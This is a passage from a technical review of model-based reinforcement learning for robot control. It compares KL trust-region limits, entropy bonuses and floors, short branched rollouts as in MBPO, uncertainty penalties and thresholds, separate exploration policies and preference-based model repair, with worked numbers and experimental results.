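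These are worst cases, because an update normally uses part of its KL to move the mean. If half goes to the mean, halving σ takes ten updates. If the mean stays fixed but σ shrinks for all six joints of a robot at once, the joints share the limit and halving takes about 17 updates.

A tighter limit won't keep the policy random, because it slows progress and the loss of randomness equally. For small updates, the distance the mean can move and the fraction by which σ can shrink are both proportional to √δ. If every update uses half its KL to move the mean and half to reduce σ, the mean's steps shrink along with σ and add up to only about 1.4 times the original σ, whatever the value of δ. In the worked example, with σ = 0.5 and a best action 3 units away, the mean would stall after about 0.7 units.

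### Which policy comes first in the KL

The two directions of KL are nearly equal for small updates but differ greatly for larger ones. With a limit of 0.01 nats, σ can fall by 9.2% under one direction and 9.8% under the other.

| New σ divided by old σ | KL(old‖new) | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 6.1 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 47 | 1.8 |

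The direction of the KL therefore matters most for a cap on the total policy shift in a round, which is usually much looser than 0.01. With a cap of 0.5 nats from the data-collecting policy, σ can fall to 56% of its value in each round under KL(old‖new) and to 40% under KL(new‖old). After five rounds, σ can be down to 6% or 1% of its initial value, respectively, so the policy can lose nearly all its randomness even with a cap on the whole round.

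KL(new‖old) averages over the actions that the new policy takes, so it becomes large when the new policy often takes actions that the old one rarely took. The model has little data on those actions, whereas a narrower policy mostly takes actions that the data covers. KL(new‖old) is therefore the more natural measure of how far to trust the model. KL(old‖new) preserves variety better because it rises steeply when the new policy stops taking actions that the old one took.

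An agent that trains a network to approximate another distribution, as Serra-Gomez and colleagues did with their planner, must also choose a direction for the KL. If the planner goes left around an obstacle half the time and right the other half, a network that copies only the left-hand route has a KL(network‖planner) of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but an enormous KL(planner‖network). Training with KL(planner‖network) therefore keeps both routes, although a single Gaussian would also have to put probability on paths through the obstacle.

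### What a narrow policy costs when the model is wrong

Suppose the model is wrong about actions more than 1 unit above the policy's mean. A policy with σ = 0.5 takes such an action in about 68 of 3,000 real steps. With σ = 0.25, it takes only about one in 30,000 steps, which is far too few to correct the model.

If the model overestimates the return of actions the policy rarely tries, the policy will try them more often and the new data will correct the model. If the model underestimates their return, the policy will try them only by chance, so a narrow policy can settle on a mediocre action while the model's predictions for better ones stay wrong.

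A narrow policy also learns more slowly once the data improve, because the same KL limit allows smaller changes to its mean. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced the model-free method REPPO, describes the extreme case in which the entropy of the data-collecting policy collapses and the KL limit blocks any further updates.

A tight KL limit restricts exploration even when σ stays constant, because it keeps the new data close to the old. With a total shift of 0.01 nats per round, the old and new action distributions overlap by 94%, so roughly 2,830 of 3,000 new actions could equally have come from the old policy. With 0.5 nats, the overlap is 62%, and about 1,850 could have. *Beyond Conservatism* argues more generally that a cautious policy that collects its own data gathers most of its real experience where the model is already good. The same problem limited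 ME-TRPO's performance when the true return determined when policy training stopped.

### Paying the policy to stay random

The most common remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds λ times the policy's entropy to the objective. The entropy of a one-dimensional Gaussian is ln σ + 1.42, so halving σ always loses 0.69 nats of it. In the example where randomness costs cσ², the bonus balances that cost at:

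σ = √(λ/(2c))

With λ = 0.005 and c = 0.5, σ settles at 0.07. A model error that makes the predicted peak 100 times sharper would shrink σ to 0.007. An entropy bonus, like a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient, offers less protection as the model's error grows.

Luo and colleagues added such a bonus to TRPO's objective in SLBO. They tried λ values of 0, 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005 on the simulated ant, with ten runs for each. A larger bonus gave faster learning and a higher final return. They used 0.005 for all five bodies. This was the largest value they tried, so a larger one might have worked better. They name the bonus and the number of policy updates as the two settings that mattered most.

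They also found that the bonus could hurt late in training, so they switched it off for the second half. This makes sense because once the policy is near its best, random actions lose more reward than the agent can gain by learning from them.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the bonus diversifies the real data and so prevents the policy from overfitting to the model. That may be only part of the explanation, because SLBO already adds noise when it collects real data. Each noise value partly carries over into the next, and if the agent updates the noise once per step, its typical size is about 0.57 on an action scale from −1 to 1. The bonus helped even with this noise, so some of its benefit may come from training inside the model, where a policy with more varied actions can't rely on a model error confined to a narrow range of them. The ablation doesn't separate the two effects, and it kept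 the KL limit at 0.01 throughout.

The bonus doesn't explain SLBO's lead over its closest rival, a version of model-based TRPO that trains the model and the policy one after the other, because that method used the same bonus.

### Fixing the noise

A simpler solution is to fix σ rather than let the policy learn it. Matsushima and colleagues did this in BREMEN, the method that restarts from a clone of the data-collecting policy. Their policy network outputs only a mean, and the agent adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to it, both in imagined rollouts and when collecting real data. They compared several fixed noise levels with a σ that the network learned for each state, and used 0.1 in all their experiments because it performed consistently well.

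The comparison covered only the half-cheetah, with 200,000 real steps per deployment, so it is modest evidence that 0.1 suits other bodies. Keeping σ fixed is sound in principle, though, because the whole KL limit is used to move the mean and the direction of the KL no longer matters. BREMEN, as generally described, instead resets σ to 1 after each deployment, which restores any lost randomness.

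Low fixed noise makes each update small. With σ = 0.1 and BREMEN's usual limit of 0.05 nats, the mean can move about 0.03 units per update, so crossing the range from −1 to 1 takes at least 63 updates. BREMEN makes 2,000 updates per deployment, so this is a small part of its total, but it would be very slow for an agent that needed fresh real data for every update.

Kurutach and colleagues instead left σ alone during policy training and added the randomness during data collection. Their method, ME-TRPO, draws a random σ between 0 and 3 for each real rollout. The policy with σ = 0.25 in the earlier example takes an action more than 1 unit above its mean 0.1 times in 3,000 steps on average. With ME-TRPO's noise on the same action scale, it would do so about 640 times, however narrow the policy had become. About a third of the rollouts have a σ below 1, so the data still include behaviour close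 to what the policy does in the model.

This is a neat solution to the problem of narrow data because it works with any KL limit. But Kurutach and colleagues didn't vary the noise in their ablations, so its contribution to ME-TRPO's results is unknown. A σ of 3 is also much more acceptable in a simulator than on a physical robot, where violent random movements could damage the motors.

### A KL limit with an entropy floor

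An entropy floor sets a minimum entropy, and the algorithm works out how large a bonus is needed to meet it. Like a hard KL limit, and unlike a fixed entropy bonus or KL penalty, the floor holds however sharp the peaks in the model are.

Researchers have paired the floor with a KL limit since at least 2015, when MORE (model-based relative entropy stochastic search) was introduced. *Regret-Aware Black-Box Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control* (2022), which builds on MORE, describes the problem as finding the parameters that maximise a function using only noisy samples of its value. In robotics, the parameters could be a controller's settings, and the function could measure how well the robot does its task. The "model" in MORE's name is a local approximation of that function, not a dynamics model.

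Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Using Trust Regions*, apply both constraints to a planner that, like TD-MPC2's, repeatedly shifts a Gaussian over sequences of future controls towards the cheaper ones. Each iteration minimises the expected cost subject to KL(new‖old) ≤ ε and a minimum entropy. The exact solution is:

new ∝ old^(η/(η+α)) × e^(−cost/(η+α))

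Here η is the multiplier for the KL limit and α is the multiplier for the entropy floor. When the entropy is above the floor, α is zero and the update multiplies the old distribution by e^(−cost/η), as in PI². If the cost is bowl-shaped, this always makes a Gaussian narrower. When the floor takes effect, α is positive and the update raises the old distribution to a power below 1, which widens it. For example, if α equals η, the exponent is ½, which doubles the Gaussian's variance before the cost term narrows it again.

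In a cart-pole task, where a cart has to swing a pole upright, Walker and colleagues found that a KL limit of ε = 2 gave the lowest cost with 100 samples and five iterations. Looser limits led to worse plans, and tighter ones needed more iterations. This limit covers the whole planned sequence, so it isn't comparable with a limit of 0.01 nats on one action.

The entropy floor made little difference in the main comparisons, which used at most ten iterations. It did matter in a deliberately difficult test with only two controls, 100 iterations and a starting guess far from the best plan. The Gaussian collapsed before reaching the best plan when there was no floor, but reached it with a minimum entropy of 0, which corresponds to an average σ of about 0.24.

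That suggests an entropy floor is most useful when the policy is updated many times in a row, as it is inside a learned model. However, the planner used the true dynamics, so the experiment shows only that the floor keeps the search going, not that it helps to correct a wrong model.

REPPO applies the same two constraints to a neural-network policy. As *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the KL multiplier rises when the policy exceeds its KL limit, and the weight on entropy rises when the entropy falls below its target. REPPO improves value and entropy in states where the KL is within the limit and only reduces the KL in the others, which partly addresses the weakness of limiting the average KL across states.

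REPPO measures its KL in the forward direction, KL(old‖new), on the grounds that this makes training more stable when the objective also raises entropy. This is plausible because doubling σ gives a KL of 0.32 nats in this direction and 0.81 in the other (see the table above). *FERPO* (2026) instead limits the average KL(new‖old) and adds a minimum average entropy. By the earlier argument, this combination is attractive for a learned model because the KL limit keeps the policy near the model's data and the entropy minimum preserves variety. However, neither *FERPO* nor REPPO uses a learned dynamics model.

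An entropy term doesn't always replace a KL limit. In *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies with an objective that rewards entropy, and limited how far each update could change the process that generates actions. Removing the limit significantly reduced performance on two groups of simulated tasks, while a tight limit of 0.01 slowed learning. The method needed the limit only when training on fresh data from the current policy. When the agent reused old data, the method did well without the limit on seven difficult walking and running tasks.

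An agent with a learned model could sensibly set its entropy floor relative to the data-collecting policy. For example, if the entropy in each action dimension may fall by at most 0.1 nats per round, σ can shrink by at most about 10% per round, regardless of the number of updates. Halving σ would then take at least seven rounds of real data instead of eight updates. This suggestion is based on arithmetic, and none of the experiments above tested it.

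### A separate policy for collecting data

All these remedies use one policy both to perform well and to explore. *Beyond Conservatism* separates these two tasks in a method called RECON. Because RECON is an imitation-learning method, it uses a discriminator, a network trained to recognise expert behaviour, instead of a given reward. To keep the method conservative, it penalises uncertain predictions instead of imposing a KL limit.

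The main policy earns the discriminator's score minus ten times the model's uncertainty, which RECON measures by the disagreement within an ensemble. A second policy, the explorer, earns the same score plus ten times the uncertainty, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 called recoverability. To calculate it, RECON:

1. takes the last state of an imagined rollout by the explorer;
2. runs the main policy from there for five more steps in the model;
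3. checks how expert-like the behaviour is over the last three steps, compared with the main policy's usual score.

The explorer therefore gets the most reward for reaching states that the model predicts poorly but from which the main policy could still recover.

In a real episode of 500 steps, the explorer acts for 150 steps, in 15 bursts of ten, and the main policy acts for the other 350. Data from both train the same model. The explorer is not part of the final policy.

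The most useful comparison is with CMIL, an earlier method with the same cautious objective for its main policy but no explorer. The table shows results averaged over three runs, in ordinary conditions and with a delay that was absent from both methods' training.

| Task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL, with delay | RECON, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper standing (return) | 906 | 909 | 409 | 596 |
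| Walker running (return) | 421 | 594 | 133 | 185 |
| Opening a drawer | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| Closing a faucet | 30% | 70% | 5% | 85% |
| Pressing a handle | 75% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Hammering | 0% | 2.5% | 8% | 26% |
| U-shaped maze | 40% | 45% | 37% | 44% |
| Point maze | 41% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The explorer made a large difference on the walker, the faucet and the point maze, and little or none on several other tasks. RECON did worse in a few conditions. For example, success at opening the drawer fell from 100% to 93% when the robot was pushed suddenly or its dynamics changed. Its faucet policy did better with the delay than without it, which suggests that these figures, based on three runs, are very noisy.

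The model's 15-step prediction error on expert behaviour was also 7% to 38% lower than CMIL's on six of the eight tasks and about the same on the other two. Exploring wherever the model was uncertain, without checking recoverability, worked early on but led to worse results later, especially on the walker and the point maze. The agent probably collected too much of its real experience in states irrelevant to the task.

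The same split could work with a KL limit, because the explorer can try very different actions without taking the data far from the main policy. If the main policy supplies 70% of the recorded actions in a state, no action is more than 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as likely under that policy as in the data. The KL divergence from the main policy to the mixed data therefore can't exceed ln 1.43 ≈ 0.36 nats, whatever the explorer does. The agent could then give the main policy a tight limit and the explorer a much looser one. On a physical robot the explorer would still need some restraint, because the model only estimates recoverability and is least reliable where the explorer goes.

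## Limiting the use of the model instead of the policy

RECON keeps its main policy cautious by penalising uncertain predictions instead of imposing a KL limit. Several other methods also let the policy change freely and restrict how the agent uses the model. They shorten the imagined rollouts, deduct reward where the predictions look unreliable, or stop the rollout there. The best known, MBPO, only shortens the rollouts.

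### Short rollouts from real states

MBPO, by Janner and colleagues, works like this:

1. Before every 1,000 real steps, fit an ensemble of seven neural networks to all the real data. Each network predicts the next state and the reward as a Gaussian.
2. After each real step, pick 400 states at random from the real data. From each one, run the current policy in the model for k steps, with a randomly chosen network making each prediction.
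3. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the imagined steps, then take the next real step.

The updates use SAC, the model-free algorithm from the comparisons with BREMEN. SAC is off-policy, so it can learn from steps that an older policy took, and imagined steps stay useful after the policy has changed. It also trains a value function, which estimates the return after the last imagined step, so the rollouts can be very short even when the task is long.

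SAC's update contains a KL divergence, but it measures the distance to a distribution that favours high-value actions, not to an earlier policy. The update therefore doesn't keep the policy close to the one that collected the data, and the policy can go through 20,000 to 40,000 updates before the next refit, compared with four in PAL, the cautious scheme of Rajeswaran and colleagues. MBPO limits the effect of model error by starting its rollouts from recorded states. A one-step rollout from a recorded state can go wrong only through an unfamiliar action, whereas a long rollout can also reach unfamiliar states.

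Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on six simulated tasks, from an inverted pendulum to a humanoid, at their full length of 1,000 steps. MBPO did as well on the ant after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time on the hopper and 40 minutes on the two-legged walker. MBPO learned faster than SLBO, which uses KL-limited updates, but the two methods also differ in their learners and rollouts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL limit.

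They then varied the design on the hopper.

| Version | Result on the hopper |
|---|---|
| SAC with as many updates as MBPO but no model | Slightly faster than ordinary SAC, but slower than MBPO |
| Rollouts of 1 step throughout | Kept much of MBPO's advantage |
| Rollouts growing from 1 to 15 steps | Best |
| Rollouts of 200 steps | Model still accurate enough, but worse results than with shorter rollouts |
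| Rollouts of 500 steps | Too inaccurate to learn from |

For three of the six tasks, they kept the rollout length at one step throughout.

They also looked for model exploitation and found little. On the hopper, returns in the model were highly correlated with returns in the real environment, and on the other tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. So, at least on these tasks, an agent can avoid exploiting the model without limiting the policy.

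### What the bounds recommend

Janner and colleagues also derived bounds for these rollouts, which they call branched because each one branches off from a recorded state. With the same symbols as in their bound for full-length rollouts (ε_m for model error, ε_π for policy shift), the worst-case bound is:

real return ≥ branched return − 2r_max [ γ^(k+1)ε_π/(1−γ)² + (γ^k + 2)ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ) ]

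A longer rollout shrinks the terms with γ^k, because the new policy has more time to move away from the states that the old policy chose, but each step also adds model error. One extra step reduces the γ^k terms by at most ε_π/(1−γ) and adds (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ), which is at least twice as much. According to the bound, the best rollout length is therefore zero for any values of ε_m, ε_π and γ, so the agent should never use its model.

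Their other bound replaces this worst case with ε_m′, the model error on the new policy's own states, which their measurements of error against KL can estimate:

real return ≥ branched return − 2r_max [ γ^(k+1)ε_π/(1−γ)² + γ^k ε_π/(1−γ) + kε_m′/(1−γ) ]

The first two terms add up to γ^k ε_π/(1−γ)². Lengthening a rollout of k steps by one more therefore helps as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m′, and the best length is:

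k = ln(ε_π/ε_m′) / ln(1/γ), rounded up, or zero if ε_m′ is at least ε_π

The table uses γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a policy shift of 0.07, which by Pinsker's inequality corresponds to TRPO's KL limit of 0.01 nats.

| Model error ε_m′ | Best rollout length | Possible loss at that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 194 steps | 587 |
| 0.05 | 34 steps | 1,335 |
| 0.08 | 0 steps | 1,400 |

Two returns can't differ by more than 200 here, so the bound guarantees nothing at any rollout length. The lengths it recommends also don't match the experiments. On the hopper, 200-step rollouts did worse than short ones, even though the model was accurate enough for them. One likely reason is that the bound ignores the value function, which already provides most of what a long rollout would add.

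If the model error stays fixed, the formula makes longer rollouts look better as the policy shift grows, because the recorded starting states then represent the new policy badly. But a larger shift also takes the policy to states where the model is less accurate. In the next table, the error therefore starts at 0.01 and grows in proportion to the shift. The slopes are illustrative.

| Policy shift ε_π | Error fixed at 0.01 | Slope 0.1 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 |
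|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 194 steps | 141 | 44 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 263 steps | 176 | 56 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 332 steps | 199 | 63 | 0 |

If model error rises with policy shift at a slope below 1, the best rollout length still increases with the shift, but it levels off at 230 steps for a slope of 0.1 and 69 for a slope of 0.5. The best length falls only if the error grows faster than in proportion to the shift, which could well happen once the policy moves away from the data the model was trained on. If doubling the shift from 0.07 to 0.14 raised the error from 0.01 to 0.05, the best length would drop from 194 steps to 103.

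Short rollouts reduce the effect of policy shift but don't remove it. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion, proving that branched rollouts resemble long real ones when the new policy is close to the data-collecting policy and the model is accurate. It also shows that extremely short rollouts can produce a policy that optimises only the immediate reward. MBPO's value function guards against this if its estimates are good.

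### Penalising or ending uncertain rollouts

MBPO depends on fresh real data to correct its model. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset gets none, so an error that the policy finds will stay in the model for the rest of training. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, address this by lowering the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is an upper limit on the model's error for that state and action.

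The formula comes from an identity like the one in Luo and colleagues' proofs, but with imagined steps and values from the real environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model's error changes the expected value of the next state by at most 1/(1−γ) times its total variation error, and the identity multiplies this by γ. Setting λ = γ/(1−γ) therefore makes the penalised return a lower bound on the real return.

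The penalised return also falls short of the real return by at most twice the policy's total penalty. The learned policy, which has the best penalised return, therefore has a real return that is lower than any other policy's by at most twice that other policy's total penalty. At γ = 0.99, where the maximum return is 100, a policy whose steps have an average u of 0.001 has a total penalty of 9.9, so the learned policy's return can be at most 19.8 lower. This guarantee does not depend on how far either policy is from the data in KL terms.

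The guarantee is unattainable in practice. At γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so a model error of 0.01 would cancel almost the entire reward for a step. The agent also can't calculate a true upper limit on the error, so Yu and colleagues estimate it from the networks' predicted variance and tune λ. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls such estimates heuristics and describes MOPO as a single round of MBPO with a penalty. The predicted variance can also be high because the environment is random. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this kind typically use the disagreement between networks instead, which measures uncertainty due to lack of data.

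Yu and colleagues found that even plain MBPO did much better than SAC on fixed datasets. Adding the penalty improved results further on a standard benchmark and on two tasks that differed from those in the data. A policy held close to the recorded behaviour would struggle with such tasks, which is the main argument for a penalty over a KL limit.

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, sets an uncertainty threshold instead. An imagined rollout ends once it passes the threshold, so the policy can't earn any reward beyond that point. Yu and colleagues argue that a penalty is more flexible because the policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. Suppose a robot can earn 50 more reward by crossing two uncertain steps, each with a penalty of 3. The robot crosses if it is trained with the penalty, but not if the steps exceed a threshold that ends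 the rollout. The threshold is safer if the model is wrong about what lies beyond those steps.

### Where the two kinds of limit disagree

A penalty or threshold that depends on the model's uncertainty can allow a large policy change in one state and block a small one in another, whereas a KL limit treats a given change the same way in every state.

| Policy change | KL limit | Uncertainty penalty |
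|---|---|---|
| The mean moves 2σ in a state where the data include many different actions | Blocks it, at 2 nats | Allows it |
| The mean moves 0.1σ at the point where a gripper starts to lose its hold, and the networks disagree | Allows it, at 0.005 nats | Discourages it |
| The mean moves 2σ to an action missing from the data, and the networks agree on a wrong prediction | Blocks it | Allows it |
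| Familiar actions lead to an unfamiliar state, and the networks disagree | Allows it | Discourages it |
| The mean moves 0.1σ, and the networks agree on a wrong prediction | Allows it | Allows it |

The penalty does better in the first, second and fourth cases, so its supporters have a strong argument when the uncertainty estimate is good. The third case favours the KL limit. The networks can share a mistake, as ME-TRPO's ensemble can, but an agent can compute the KL divergence between two known policies without a model.

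Under both kinds of limit, a cautious policy gathers little data where the model is poor, which is why *Beyond Conservatism* adds a separate explorer. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* likewise warns that the reward penalty in M2AC, an earlier extension of MBPO, can stop the agent from expanding the region its model covers.

### Rollouts that end at different lengths

At a given stage of training, MBPO uses the same length for every rollout, although the model is usually more accurate in some states than in others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* introduces MACURA, which decides separately for each rollout when to stop. At every imagined step, it measures how much the networks' predictions of the next state differ, using a symmetrised KL divergence. This KL is between those predictions, not between policies. The rollout ends when the disagreement passes a threshold, or after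 ten steps.

MACURA adjusts the threshold during training. Every rollout starts from a real state, so the disagreement at its first step indicates what is normal near the data. MACURA takes the 95th percentile of these first-step values, averages it over all rounds so far and multiplies the average by a factor ξ, the only setting that needs tuning for each task. On the humanoid, the threshold fell as the model improved, and holding it constant made learning unstable.

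MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO and M2AC on most of the simulated tasks, and often ended up better than SAC. Part of the difference came from exploration. In the main comparison, MACURA added time-correlated noise to its real actions, whereas MBPO and M2AC acted without noise. Without this noise, MACURA did much worse on the humanoid. Carefully tuned rollout lengths also made MBPO competitive with M2AC.

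The humanoid experiments with ξ are more useful for a comparison with KL limits. A large ξ led to model exploitation, as expected, but a small one also made learning unstable. The paper attributes the instability at small ξ to the value function overfitting, because very strict limits leave only a narrow range of imagined data. Too much caution with the model can therefore destabilise learning as well as slow it.

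When each step of a rollout uses a randomly chosen network, the differences between networks add randomness, and the rollout spreads out further than the real environment would. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Infoprop, a method that estimates how much of the spread comes from model error rather than the environment and removes most of that part. Infoprop also keeps a running total of the information about the real state lost to model error.

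A rollout stops in either of two cases:

- A single step loses more information than 99% of predictions on the real data do.
- The total loss exceeds 100 times the loss of a very precise prediction, one at the 1st percentile.

A rollout can last about 100 steps if every step is that precise, but only about ten if each step loses ten times as much.

On the hopper, after 120,000 real steps, Infoprop produced rollouts of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the real distribution, while MBPO's predictions spread widely over 11 steps. An agent using Infoprop learned at least as well as MACURA on several tasks and clearly better than MBPO. It was unstable on the humanoid, where Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the value function overfitted. They also assume that the networks' average prediction is unbiased wherever the agent uses the model. If the networks share a mistake, that assumption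 fails, and Infoprop could produce long rollouts that are wrong despite having little spread.

### When neither limit helps

MBPO was originally tested on tasks from OpenAI Gym. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) tests it on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine and has similar robots. The experiments used one-step rollouts, which matched the original results on six Gym tasks. On six of the 15 new tasks, MBPO never improved on a random policy, whereas SAC, which is MBPO without the model, learned straight away.

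On all six Gym tasks, the model's prediction error settled well below 25% of the size of the true values. On the tasks where MBPO failed, it stayed above 25%, and for the hopper tasks it exceeded 100%, even on the data the model had learned from. Imagined steps normally make up about 95% of MBPO's training data, but on a humanoid task even a small share of them ruined learning.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the simulator, so every prediction was exact. Some failing tasks became learnable, but MBPO still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC on four of the six tasks they tried. Neither a KL limit nor a shorter rollout can fix this, because there was no model error left. Part of the problem seems to be that MBPO makes 20 updates for each real step, while SAC makes one. Periodically resetting the policy and value networks helped on some tasks, but SAC with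 the same resets did better still.

*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traced MBPO's failures on some tasks to two problems in how it trains its model. The model predicts the reward together with the change in state, and on those tasks the two had very different scales. Training neglected the reward, so the model predicted rewards close to zero and the value function became far too pessimistic. Predicting the change in state instead of the next state also made the model's predictions much more uncertain.

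Their repair scales each target separately and predicts the next state directly, and it needed both changes to work. With the same settings on every task, the repaired MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks that the later paper counts as failures, and it still did well in Gym.

They also tested two methods that build on MBPO and filter, penalise or reject uncertain imagined data. Both failed in the same way until they received the same fix, which is the clearest evidence that limiting the use of a model can't make up for training it badly. The direction of the error also matters. A KL limit stops a policy from chasing rewards that the model overestimates, but here the model underestimated nearly everything, so the policy had no inflated rewards to chase.

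### Repairing the model

In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues correct the model without collecting new real data. A person picks the more physically realistic of two short imagined rollouts, without needing to know how to do the task. In the maze example from the first section, the person would reject the rollout that passes through a wall.

The training step then adjusts the dynamics model to make the preferred rollout more likely:

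P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-probabilities that the model gives to the two rollouts. If the model makes the first rollout e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the second, the formula gives an 88% chance that the person prefers the first. If the person prefers the second, training shifts probability towards it.

These labels carry little information, and a model trained from scratch needed about a million of them to match one trained on 1,000 real transitions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore start from a model trained on real data and request labels mostly for states where the ensemble's predictions disagree. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on 500 transitions, before and after adding 1,600 labels.

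| Maze size | Before repair | Labels spread evenly | Labels where the ensemble disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, evenly spread labels made the model worse, while the targeted ones improved it. The labels came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so the experiments don't show how well people would do. The maze results measure prediction accuracy and uncertainty, not whether a policy trained in the repaired model does better. Repair should be much harder for a real robot, because a person would notice a hand passing through a table but not a 5% error in friction. The method chooses its questions by ensemble disagreement, so it can miss errors that the networks share.

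### Choosing between them

There is little direct evidence on how a KL limit compares with these methods. PAL learned from less real data than MBPO, but the two differ in much more than the limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* combines a KL limit with an uncertainty penalty in a method called MOPO-PPO. Without the penalty its robots fell, so a KL target on each update was not enough there. Testing the penalty without the KL target would show whether PPO's limit was needed.

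A fair comparison would train the same agent with neither limit, with each alone, and with both, and would measure the KL from the data-collecting policy rather than from the previous update. None of the studies above did this, so the choice has to be based on what each method needs.

Short rollouts suit an agent that can constantly collect new data and has an off-policy learner with a reliable value function. Short rollouts also need the least tuning, and one-step rollouts are a good starting point. If the agent still learns more slowly than SAC, the first thing to check is how accurately the model predicts rewards and states on its own data.

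An uncertainty penalty is the better choice for a large, varied but fixed dataset, especially when the task differs from the recorded behaviour. It requires an ensemble whose disagreement rises where the model is wrong. The agent can test this on held-out real data by checking whether the steps with the most disagreement also have the largest errors.

A KL limit measured from the data-collecting policy is safer than relying on ensemble disagreement when the data are narrow, because the networks may agree on wrong predictions just outside the data. It also suits a single very large model, such as the video models in Dreamer 4 and *WMPO*, since training several would multiply the computation. It is easier to justify when people must approve each new policy before a robot runs it, because it limits how much the behaviour can change even if the model is wrong.
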